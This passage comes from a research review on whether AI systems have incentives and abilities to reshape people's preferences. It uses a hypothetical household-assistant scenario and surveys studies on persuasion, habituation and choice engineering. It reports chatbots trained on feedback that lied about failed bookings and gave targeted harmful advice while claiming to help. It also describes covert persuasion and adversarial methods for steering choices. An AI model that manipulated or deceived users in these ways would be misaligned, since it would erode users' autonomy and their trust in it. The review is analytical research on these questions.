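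The comparison doesn't rule out a ninth objective that does better. Its few toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. People in the model can score what the AI does but not how their own preferences changed, so the model can't directly represent preferences about preference change. On the other hand, the model assumes that the AI knows every θ and how each one changes, so the difficulty would remain even with perfect knowledge of people's stated preferences. Real systems would have to learn both from imperfect ratings.

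### The planning horizon

One result in the paper applies when the person has two possible states, chance plays no part, and the change of state cannot be undone. If the long-run average score per step can be higher after the change than without it, by any fixed margin, then every best policy under real-time reward brings the change about once the horizon is long enough. The early loss happens once and the gain repeats, so over a long enough horizon the gain outweighs almost any early loss. The result doesn't show that an AI with a short horizon would be safe, because it only covers long horizons.

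A shorter horizon can prevent influence in two ways. An AI that counts only three months cannot learn a plan that takes four, and even a plan that fits may not make up for its losses in time. In the shared-memory figures, the staged plan does worse than doing nothing if the AI counts fewer than six months, and the two tie at exactly six.

But a short horizon can also favor influence by leaving out its later effects. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users distrust the site later, so it is attractive only to a system that ignores later visits. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason, and Carroll and colleagues report that the test succeeded. They also warn that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may be long enough for a system to discover how to form addictive habits in users. No single horizon length is safe in general. In one of their constructed examples, influence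 is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

It can also be hard to tell what horizon a system has. In 2016 YouTube's recommender picked each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. It looked only one choice ahead, but the watch time it predicted depended on everything that followed. If engineers repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain it on the resulting data, each round improves the choices based on their later effects. The paper shows that with accurate enough predictions this procedure approaches what long-horizon reinforcement learning would find, but notes that accurate predictions are hard to get and that real recommenders are more complicated.

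### Making people predictable

An AI can have an incentive to influence people even if nobody scores it on approval. Suppose its only task is to predict what people will choose. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field that Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020, describes models that can affect the data they are meant to predict. The usual measure of such a model φ is its *performative risk*, E[ℓ(z; φ)], which is the expected error ℓ on data z from the distribution D(φ) that arises once φ is in use. A developer can lower this risk with a model that predicts better, or with one that changes the world so that its predictions come true.

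Predictions that change outcomes are not always bad. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness so that it can be prevented. Predictions can also change outcomes without anyone gaming the system. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the process as a cycle in which developers optimise a model, its deployment shifts the data, and they optimise again.

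In history B, the AI forecasts how people will vote. When approval is 15%, a forecaster that knows only the average can predict "no" for every household and be right 85% of the time. At 50% approval it would be right half the time, and at 70% it could predict "yes" for every household and be right 70% of the time. So an AI scored purely on accuracy would have no reason to raise approval from 15% to 70%. It would score highest if everyone voted the same way, whether yes or no.

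The pull towards acceptance has to come from another source, and one possible source is profit. *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that firms with high *performative power*, the ability to steer a population through their predictions, can move people towards profitable outcomes. Another possible source is a change in who remains in the data. If families that dislike the device stop using the AI, the forecaster will increasingly be predicting families that accept the device.

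*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is an early demonstration of how training can bring out such an incentive. The researchers distinguish incentives that are merely present from *revealed* ones, which a learner with enough capacity and experience would come to act on. In one test, a program had to predict two numbers, and a deliberately bad prediction of one made the other easier to predict in later rounds. Ordinary learning programs did not exploit this. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with altered copies of the best. Many of these programs learned to sacrifice accuracy now for easier predictions later, although the measure of success had not changed.

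They also built a toy news recommender, scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Simulated users became more interested in the topics of articles they saw, and they came back more often if they liked the articles. With the outer loop, the recommender's accuracy rose faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience. The researchers designed the simulation so that drift could happen, so the experiment shows only that the training method increased it. The increase in drift appeared in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that a system has to predict fairly well before it can exploit its influence on users.

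### What models have learned from feedback

Four years later, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small chatbot that its makers had already trained to be safe and retrained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging drug use in users who wanted encouragement.

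One of their settings comes close to engineered habituation. Simulated users asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Without being told to promote smoking, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This improved its ratings, just as the AI in the shared-memory example gains once the family has got used to recording. The researchers call this setting unrealistic because they built the enjoyable outcome into the simulation.

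Even when only 2% of simulated therapy users would reward harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background. It gave them harmful advice and gave everyone else appropriate answers. Filtering the training data sometimes made the harmful behaviour subtler. For example, a chatbot that could no longer lie about bookings learned to talk users out of travelling. When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, but it suggests that an AI could push people towards something while giving sincere-sounding arguments that it was helping them.

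The study had no human users, and its conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm over the short version. So the study offers little evidence that current training methods could discover a campaign as long as history B.

Later work used feedback from real people. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to attract "Love" reactions, the hearts that users attach to about one message in a thousand. In live tests, a version that gave hearts a small weight received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and a version with three times that weight received 28% more. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat. When the researchers pushed the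 training too far, the chatbot began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often use hearts to say goodbye.

That farewell is a clear case of raising the score without serving the user better. It does not show that anyone's preferences changed, since a user can send a heart out of politeness. The bubblier tone is harder to interpret, because users may have liked it.

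The most recent evidence makes the link between feedback and flattery look weaker than many researchers had assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human judgments about chatbot replies. The preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties in agreeableness were the most common result. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right.

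There were exceptions. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable reply in one collection and 2.3 points against it in another, so a developer's choice of raters and instructions can matter a good deal. Training a small model against automated judges whose criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness also raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points, compared with criteria that played those values down. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised it by about 7 points across 14 models, without further training.

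These findings weaken the claim that human feedback inevitably teaches AI to seek approval by any available means. They are less directly relevant to engineered habituation, because flattery means agreeing with what the user already thinks, while the AI in history B changes what people think so that they agree with its proposal. Evidence on whether training produces this second behaviour still comes mainly from simulations.

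### Fixed data and short conversations

A stronger objection is that an AI trained once on a fixed set of independent examples cannot change those examples, so nothing in its training rewards it for changing anyone. Krueger and colleagues agree that the incentive is absent in that case. Developers have also commonly trained chatbots on ratings of single replies, so the result of a vote five years later would not affect the system's reward.

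This is a good reason not to assume that every chatbot has the incentive, but it applies to fewer systems than it seems to. Fixed records can cover the same people over time, as a recommender's logs do. A system trained on them by reinforcement learning can learn that certain sequences of content lead to more clicks later, even though it never interacted with those users. Developers also usually train more than once. They release a model, collect people's reactions and train the next model on them, and the first model may already have changed the people reacting.

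Selection between models can have a similar effect. Han and colleagues found that their predictor of hearts closely tracked the results of ten earlier live tests, and they propose using it to block the release of any model that would attract fewer hearts. This resembles the outer loop in the 2020 experiments, with a company choosing between models instead of a program choosing between copies. Selecting for hearts would not favour slow changes in what users want, because hearts arrive immediately. Selecting models by how many users are still active months later might favour such changes, even if no model had been trained on more than one reply at a time.

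Short exchanges can also influence users, as clickbait and the simulated therapy users show. Developers are working on longer ones, although extending the horizon is not easy. *InterMT* (2025) collects human preferences over whole conversations that mix text and images, partly to capture how a user's preferences change from turn to turn. Its models of human judgment performed poorly on long-term preferences, and their performance declined as conversations went on.

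The objection is most convincing for the slowest kinds of habituation. Training could produce the whole of history B by trial and error only if some part of the process observed households for years and fed their eventual approval back into the AI. A company that retrained its household assistant every few months on long-term customer satisfaction would have such a process, even if nobody there thought of it that way.

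## Have today's AI systems changed what people approve of or prefer?

An influence incentive matters only if AI systems can change people. Researchers have tested whether they can in randomised experiments with thousands of participants. In most of these experiments, an AI argued for something. In a few, people used an AI and were then asked whether they wanted more of it, which is closer to what the households in history B experience.

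### Eight weeks of slipped-in arguments

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran something close to a covert campaign. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For the first four weeks, the chatbot had no instructions about basic income, and people used it to plan trips or look up economic data. The researchers then randomly split 3,160 of the voters into three groups for another eight weeks.

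One group of 1,422 people got a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the conversation had already touched on a related topic such as jobs or taxes. Another 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 kept it too, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The researchers chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance of working, since few Americans have firm views on it and it can easily come up in everyday conversations about money.

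Eight weeks of covert arguments moved attitudes 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a margin of error that extends to zero. The single open conversation moved them 0.36 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues also considered a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month. The open conversation would have shifted that vote by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by 1, too little to distinguish from zero. If 15% of people approved of shared memory at the start and opinions followed a bell curve, an effect the size of the covert campaign's would raise approval to about 16%, and one the size of the open conversation's would raise it to about 25%.

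The effect was small partly because many people never saw the message. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then put economics stories and suggested conversation topics on everybody's home screen, and by the end 60% had seen at least one mention of basic income. Over the eight weeks, people whose chatbot favoured the policy averaged three conversations that mentioned it, and those whose chatbot opposed it averaged fewer than two.

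Rarity explains only part of the result. Among people who did encounter the argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They also used people's earlier chats to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The third with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further. Seven weekly surveys detected no effect in any week and no clear growth over time.

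The mentions may have been too short. The sentences about basic income had a median length of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Their effect may also have worn off. It was 0.099 among people who had given the chatbot an opening to mention basic income within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had done so within a week. People fell into these groups according to what they happened to talk about, so the comparison is weak evidence. But if the effect of each mention faded within days, two or three mentions spread over two months would have little combined effect.

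The covert group still rated their chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, by about 0.13 standard deviations. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although their trust in it and their actual use did not measurably differ. This reluctance would be a problem for the AI in history B, because a household that stops using its assistant also drops out of the remaining steps.

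The experiment tested inserted arguments. Nobody received a basic income, lived among people who did, or had to opt out of one. A comparable test of history B would have switched on shared reminders in people's homes in June and asked them in September what they thought of recording birthdays. The result is good evidence that a chatbot has little effect when it quietly inserts arguments into ordinary conversations, but almost no evidence about what people come to accept by living with something. The instructions were also deliberately restrained, and participants had agreed beforehand that they might meet persuasive material. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small.

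### When the AI argues openly

The strong effect of the open conversation fits other recent work. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy issues. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped pick the issues, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale of agreement.

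The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across the different kinds of persuader, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far people's views moved, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims. This may help explain the weak result for basic income, since a chatbot that can add only a sentence or two has little room for claims.

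Open argument can also win over people who start out opposed. Among participants who at first disagreed with a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders. In the experiments on smells, unpleasant odours stayed unpleasant despite repeated exposure. A planner facing a sceptical public might therefore get further by arguing than by repetition, though people can argue back.

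AI can change what people do as well as what they say. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 400 people in each of five conditions chose one of five books. The share who picked a sponsored book ranged from 22.4%, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance, to 61.1%. A donation or purchase doesn't show that the person would endorse it on reflection.

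Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether an AI persuades better when it is right. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot. The first experiment used a model whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The chatbot raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. The two effects did not differ reliably in size. An ordinary version of the same model gave similar results.

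When the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate statements, its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, it could still raise belief by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. This smaller effect is the relevant one for History B, which also contains no false statements.

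The effects also had limits. A correction straight afterwards lowered belief to below its starting level. GPT-5.2, one of four newer models in the last experiment, mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them, while the other three usually complied. People who had come to believe a theory more said they were not much more willing to post in its favour. The increase was less than ten percentage points with every model, and each increase could have been due to chance. Someone might similarly vote for shared memory in private but hesitate to recommend it to a neighbour.

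### Moral judgments and values

Talking with a chatbot may change the values people use to judge a policy, as well as their opinions about it. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from overall consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged twenty moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them once more alone. Each group's judgments moved towards its chatbot's principles and had not returned to their starting point by the final round.

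In a second experiment, 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas and then rated eleven new policies that the chatbots had not mentioned, such as compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to moral rules, which made them less willing to vote for any of the eleven. The other chatbot had no such effect. This estimate is less certain than the shift in moral judgments because it depends on a statistical model of how moral views affect policy views. If the estimate is right, an AI could change how people judge shared memory without discussing it, though the change in this experiment would have made people less open to new policies.

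*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had only 53 participants, 47 of whom returned after two weeks. They rated how wrong certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness when it was below. Ratings shifted in both directions, and the shifts were still present two weeks later. The difference between the immediate and later ratings was not statistically significant, although the abstract describes the effect as growing stronger over that time.

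A weakness of this design is that extreme first ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, which is also the direction the chatbot was pushing. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation, but a replication with many more people would be more reassuring. They also infer that participants did not notice the influence, because participants liked the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one equally well and found them equally convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice a persuader's influence and still like the persuader.

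An AI may shift people's values even when nobody has asked it to persuade. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything, while the others read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. Afterwards, the chatbot users gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones than the list readers did, and the direction was the same for all three chatbots. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without a chatbot.

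### How long the changes last

Several of these experiments, and a pilot for the basic-income experiment, measured people again later. In the pilot, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view.

| Experiment | What moved | Straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | Attitudes to social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks |
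| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with a policy | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| Lyu and colleagues | Difference between the two groups in rule-based judgment | 0.90 standard deviations | 0.53 after two weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues | Difference between the two groups in consequence-based judgment | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 after two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues | Wrongness ratings, chatbot arguing for strictness | Up 1.25 points on a nine-point scale | Up 1.48 points after two weeks |
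| Teng and colleagues | Wrongness ratings, chatbot arguing for leniency | Down 0.50 points | Down 0.67 points after two weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | Weight given to personal goals | 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations | Near zero by the next task |

Much of the effect often lasts a few weeks, but most of it had gone in the one experiment that measured it after months. The AI's advantage in raising donations had also disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues gave people another chance to donate about four and a half months later.

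The effects that lasted may overstate how far people's values changed. Lyu's and Teng's participants judged the same cases each time, so some may have remembered their earlier verdict and repeated it. Rahman's participants got a new dilemma each time, and there the shift did not last. This difference in design could explain the results, since remembering a verdict is easier than applying new priorities to a new case, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

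A planner could make up for the fading of these effects by repeating the conversations. None of these experiments repeated full-length arguments for the same position over several weeks, so it is unknown whether the effects would accumulate or people would tire of the arguments.

### Suggested text

AI writing assistants come closer to a default. They suggest text as the user types, and accepting a suggestion takes less effort than composing a sentence. A suggestion isn't strictly a default, because ignoring it keeps it out of the text, but somebody else has chosen the easier option.

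In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an AI assistant whose suggestions leaned toward one side. Independent judges found that these participants' posts leaned the same way, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two more experiments, on 2,582 people in total, and reported them in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024). *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social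 issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, and most people did not notice that the suggestions were biased.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* also reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift, and that the suggestions changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers think this happens because people end up writing the biased views themselves, and writing something can change what a person thinks. Their explanation resembles the usual one for the foot-in-the-door effect.

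Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, an aggregator's summary, puts the shift in opinion at about half a point on a five-point scale and adds that it occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text. If so, merely reading the suggestions must cause some of the shift. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason. It found that people who write with an AI search their own memory less for ideas and spend more of their effort judging and developing the AI's suggestions. A writer can reject a suggestion about the death penalty and still spend the next minute thinking about the point it raised.

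Research on defaults has mostly recorded what people chose, not what they thought of it. These experiments partly fill that gap by showing that an easy, preselected option also changed stated attitudes, at least immediately after the task. But accepting a few suggested sentences in one sitting is very different from living for a year with a device that came switched on. Unlike a preset switch, the suggestions also contained arguments.

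### When the option is the AI itself

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, came closer to testing habituation because they let people try the option they were judging, an AI to confide in. In two experiments with the same design, participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month, rated what they expected from an AI and from a human stranger as listeners, and said which they would choose. The researchers then assigned them a partner largely at random. Participants texted with their partner for five minutes, knowing whether it was an AI or a human, and afterwards said which they would choose next time. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

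The counts in the paper suggest that five minutes with an AI did little to win people over to AI. In the group that talked to an AI, 68% had already picked the AI before the conversation, and that share barely rose. In the group that talked to a human, 62% had picked the AI beforehand, and that share fell by about 17 percentage points. The exact changes are uncertain because the question was worded a little differently the second time, but most of the gap between the groups seems to come from people who talked to a human and then wanted to talk to another. Preferences in both groups moved toward the kind of partner people had met. The study had no group that talked to nobody, so it can't show how much each conversation did alone.

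People's ratings of specific qualities suggest that they learned something about their partner rather than just becoming familiar with it. After talking to an AI, people thought AI was less judgmental and more emotionally supportive than they had expected, the latter by about one point on a seven-point scale. After talking to a human, they thought human listeners were much less judgmental than before, but no more supportive. Those who had asked for a human and got one found that person less supportive than they had hoped. If familiarity had simply made people like their partner more, every rating should have improved.

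This doesn't rule out familiarity, however. Someone who dreads confiding in a machine may relax after a few minutes and then describe it as supportive because the dread has gone. The ratings may also reflect more than what people learned about the AI. People who had asked for an AI rated its empathy higher than people who had not, although an automated comparison found no difference in how empathetic its replies to the two groups were.

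The third experiment in this line, which Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, lasted 28 days. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and were randomly assigned to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Before and after the experiment, they said whom they would like to talk to about personal issues, with more than one answer allowed. Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share who picked AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share for humans fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

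| Topic of the daily conversations | Picked AI at the start | Picked AI after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal matters | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Impersonal matters | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The last row is the most informative. These people used the same chatbot every day for a month but became no more willing to confide in it. So general familiarity with the chatbot was not enough. People had to use it for the purpose in question, or at least be free to.

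The remaining explanations for the other groups are that they learned ChatGPT responds kindly to personal troubles, or that they got used to an activity that felt odd at first. Preference for AI rose most among people whose chatbot often validated their feelings, which fits the first explanation. But people who were already warming to the chatbot may have told it more, and so received more validation. A month is also too short to answer some of the most important questions, such as whether confiding in a chatbot weakens a friendship over several years.

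Another weakness of the experiment is that the final analysis included fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Many of those left out had skipped daily tasks or surveys, and people who disliked the conversations were probably more likely to do so. The sample therefore mostly leaves out people who gave up on the conversations, while a vote on shared memory would include households that had given up on it.

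The groups also started with different preferences, although people were assigned to them at random. The personal and impersonal groups differed by 11 percentage points, more than chance would usually produce in a sample of this size. The gap could have arisen if people who were wary of AI dropped out more often when they had to discuss personal matters with it. After the researchers adjusted for each person's starting preference, the odds of picking AI at the end were still about three times as high in the personal group as in the impersonal one, but this adjustment cannot fully correct for dropout. The study also recorded only what people said they would prefer, not whom they turned to when something went wrong.

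### Getting used to the chatbot

In two somewhat shorter experiments on other chatbots, people also warmed to the chatbot over time. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot every day for five days. One version had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. People felt closer to the chatbot with each day and found it more competent and useful. This happened at much the same rate with all three versions, so it did not depend on the chatbot having information about the user.

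After the five days, people also agreed more readily that it is acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot, by 0.47 points on the rating scale, and to share intimate information with one, by 0.74 points. This is probably the closest these experiments come to the kind of habituation that matters for history B, because people came to approve more of a practice by taking part in something close to it. Their ratings of the appropriateness of the chatbot's replies stayed flat, so they were not just marking everything higher. But Akbulut and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions twice or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

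Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot, one instructed to agree with them and support their views. Others used a neutral chatbot, a chatbot that challenged them, or no chatbot. People usually preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but the sycophantic chatbot weakened that preference by 0.19 standard deviations compared with the neutral one. Its users also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, though they spent no less time with other people.

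The narrowing appeared early and then held steady, which looks more like a quick response to being agreed with than like slow habituation. But over the three weeks, users of both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. Neither chatbot kept any memory of past conversations, so the change was presumably in the users. They may have become comfortable with the chatbot, or learned to explain themselves in ways that got better replies.

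People might also choose this treatment. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. A company that selected chatbots based on which ones people wanted to use again would also have some reason to pick the sycophantic one.

There is fair evidence that people get used to AI systems, but much less that AI systems can get people used to anything else. The increases are modest. In the 28-day experiment, the rise among people who discussed personal matters was about 0.3 standard deviations if opinions follow a bell curve, while shared memory would need a rise of 1.6. These experiments also left out most of what makes history B work. Nobody introduced an option in a series of small steps, or switched one on in people's homes and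 waited to see whether they came to approve of it. The closest case is the 171 people in Shi's shorter experiments who had asked for a human listener and got an AI. They were more likely to choose an AI next time than people who had asked for a human and got one, but they had experienced the unwanted option for only five minutes.

Familiarity with an assistant could still matter indirectly, if it made people more open to whatever the assistant proposed. The basic-income experiment gives a first hint, because participants had a month to get used to the chatbot before it began to argue about basic income. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during that month. The views of those who trusted it before the arguments began later moved by 0.060 standard deviations, and those of the rest by 0.021, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

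## What could a more capable AI add, and what would limit it?

The chatbot in the eight-week experiment could add only a sentence or two to a conversation someone else had started. A more capable household assistant with more authority could decide what a family tries first, how soon to introduce the next option, which alternatives to offer, and what happens if nobody responds. The argument for taking engineered habituation seriously is that these powers, used together over years, could change what people approve of far more than any remark could.

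### Learning which sequence works

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, gave an early demonstration of the first power, learning which order of experiences leads to a chosen result. They trained a small neural network on records of people playing a simple game, until it could predict a player's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. Another program, the adversary, then learned by trial and error to steer this network, which stood in for human players because the training took more rounds than volunteers could have sat through. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people. As each person played, the network tracked their choices and rewards and gave the adversary a running summary of what that person had learned.

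In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face worth one cent when they won. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square, so neither was better overall. Even so, the 157 players picked the adversary's target 70% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if they had no reason to favour either. The adversary assigned wins to the target when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's wins when the player was unlikely to choose that one. In simulations, it also exploited a habit of alternating between the squares.

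Another game asked people to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. This adversary could only change the order of the symbols, without seeing how anyone responded. People made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. In each of the last game's ten rounds, people could entrust money to the adversary, the researchers tripled it, and the adversary chose how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. One trained to equalise earnings narrowed the gap between the players' earnings, so the same method can also be used for a fair aim.

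What happens in the game with the squares could happen on a larger scale in history B. Suppose a recording would settle a quarrel on Tuesday and make one worse on Friday. If the assistant offers to replay the conversation only on Tuesday, the mother learns from a biased sample of real experience that recordings settle quarrels, even though nobody has lied to her.

Choosing squares in an experiment is very different from making decisions at home, though. Dezfouli and colleagues measured what people chose, not what they approved of, and the players had almost nothing at stake. The adversary also depended heavily on its model of the player. In simulations, an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the model of human players to make the target choice only 58% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that such models predict poorly in situations the original players never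 reached. Almost every situation involving shared memory would be of this kind, because no records exist of families who have lived with it. The AI would have to collect those records as it went along, from a few steps a year in each home.

Later work has tested many more people on a similar task, though they were still choosing between two sides of a screen. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched a competition to find out whether quantitative models steer choices better than psychological rules of thumb. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes the contest, in which 3,521 people made 100 choices each, again with 25 rewards on each side. One entry, RaCaS, rewarded the target side in a regular pattern with lengthening gaps, and suspended the pattern when a player chose the other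 side.

### Pace, alternatives, defaults and time

A planner who knows nothing about individual families has to set one pace for all of them. An assistant in each home could move quickly with a family that enjoyed the birthday recordings and wait a year with one that didn't. Evidence on tailoring gives this idea only weak support. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) discusses a large experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and others, in which fitting arguments to people's attitudes and demographics made them little more persuasive, while including more facts made them much more so. Adjusting the pace could work better than adjusting the arguments, since it responds to what a family does rather than who they are. Dezfouli's adversary adapted to each person in the game with the squares but not in the one with the symbols. Because the games were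 so different, the results don't show how much adapting to the individual added.

The assistant could also choose which alternatives people see. A family deciding whether to keep recordings for one year or five may never discuss keeping none. The leaders Lippmann described framed an occasional question for a mass public, whereas an assistant could frame dozens of small ones a week for every household. It could influence the evidence too. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) counts selecting which true facts and experiments to obtain as persuasion when the purpose is to influence others. A trial of shared memory could recruit families who keep losing their keys or couples who are divorcing. Either trial would produce accurate results, but the two would leave very different impressions.

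Defaults become more powerful when people depend on the service that sets them. If the same assistant runs the calendar, the front door and the messages from school, a family that leaves because of one setting has to replace everything else as well. At some point, leaving becomes so hard that a default the family could once have easily refused comes close to coercion.

Finally, one system could coordinate these choices across a whole population. It could use what it learned in the first thousand homes to plan for the next thousand, and keep to a plan for longer than most governments last. It could also influence what people believe about each other, and Linch points out that such expectations can be self-fulfilling. If the willing households on a street get the device first, the reluctant ones may conclude that everybody accepts it and give in. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive,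 especially absent mitigations* adds that such an AI could target a person, their allies and nearly all the information they see.

Each of these additions is plausible alone, but the full argument requires them to work together for years on people who are mostly thinking about other things. Linch thinks AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best human persuaders in the near future, and that this would only require being substantially better than the best politicians and diplomats at what they do, without hypnotic tricks. In a note added after most of the article was written, Linch says it now seems somewhat less likely that this will happen before AI research is fully automated.

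### The gap between the laboratory and the world

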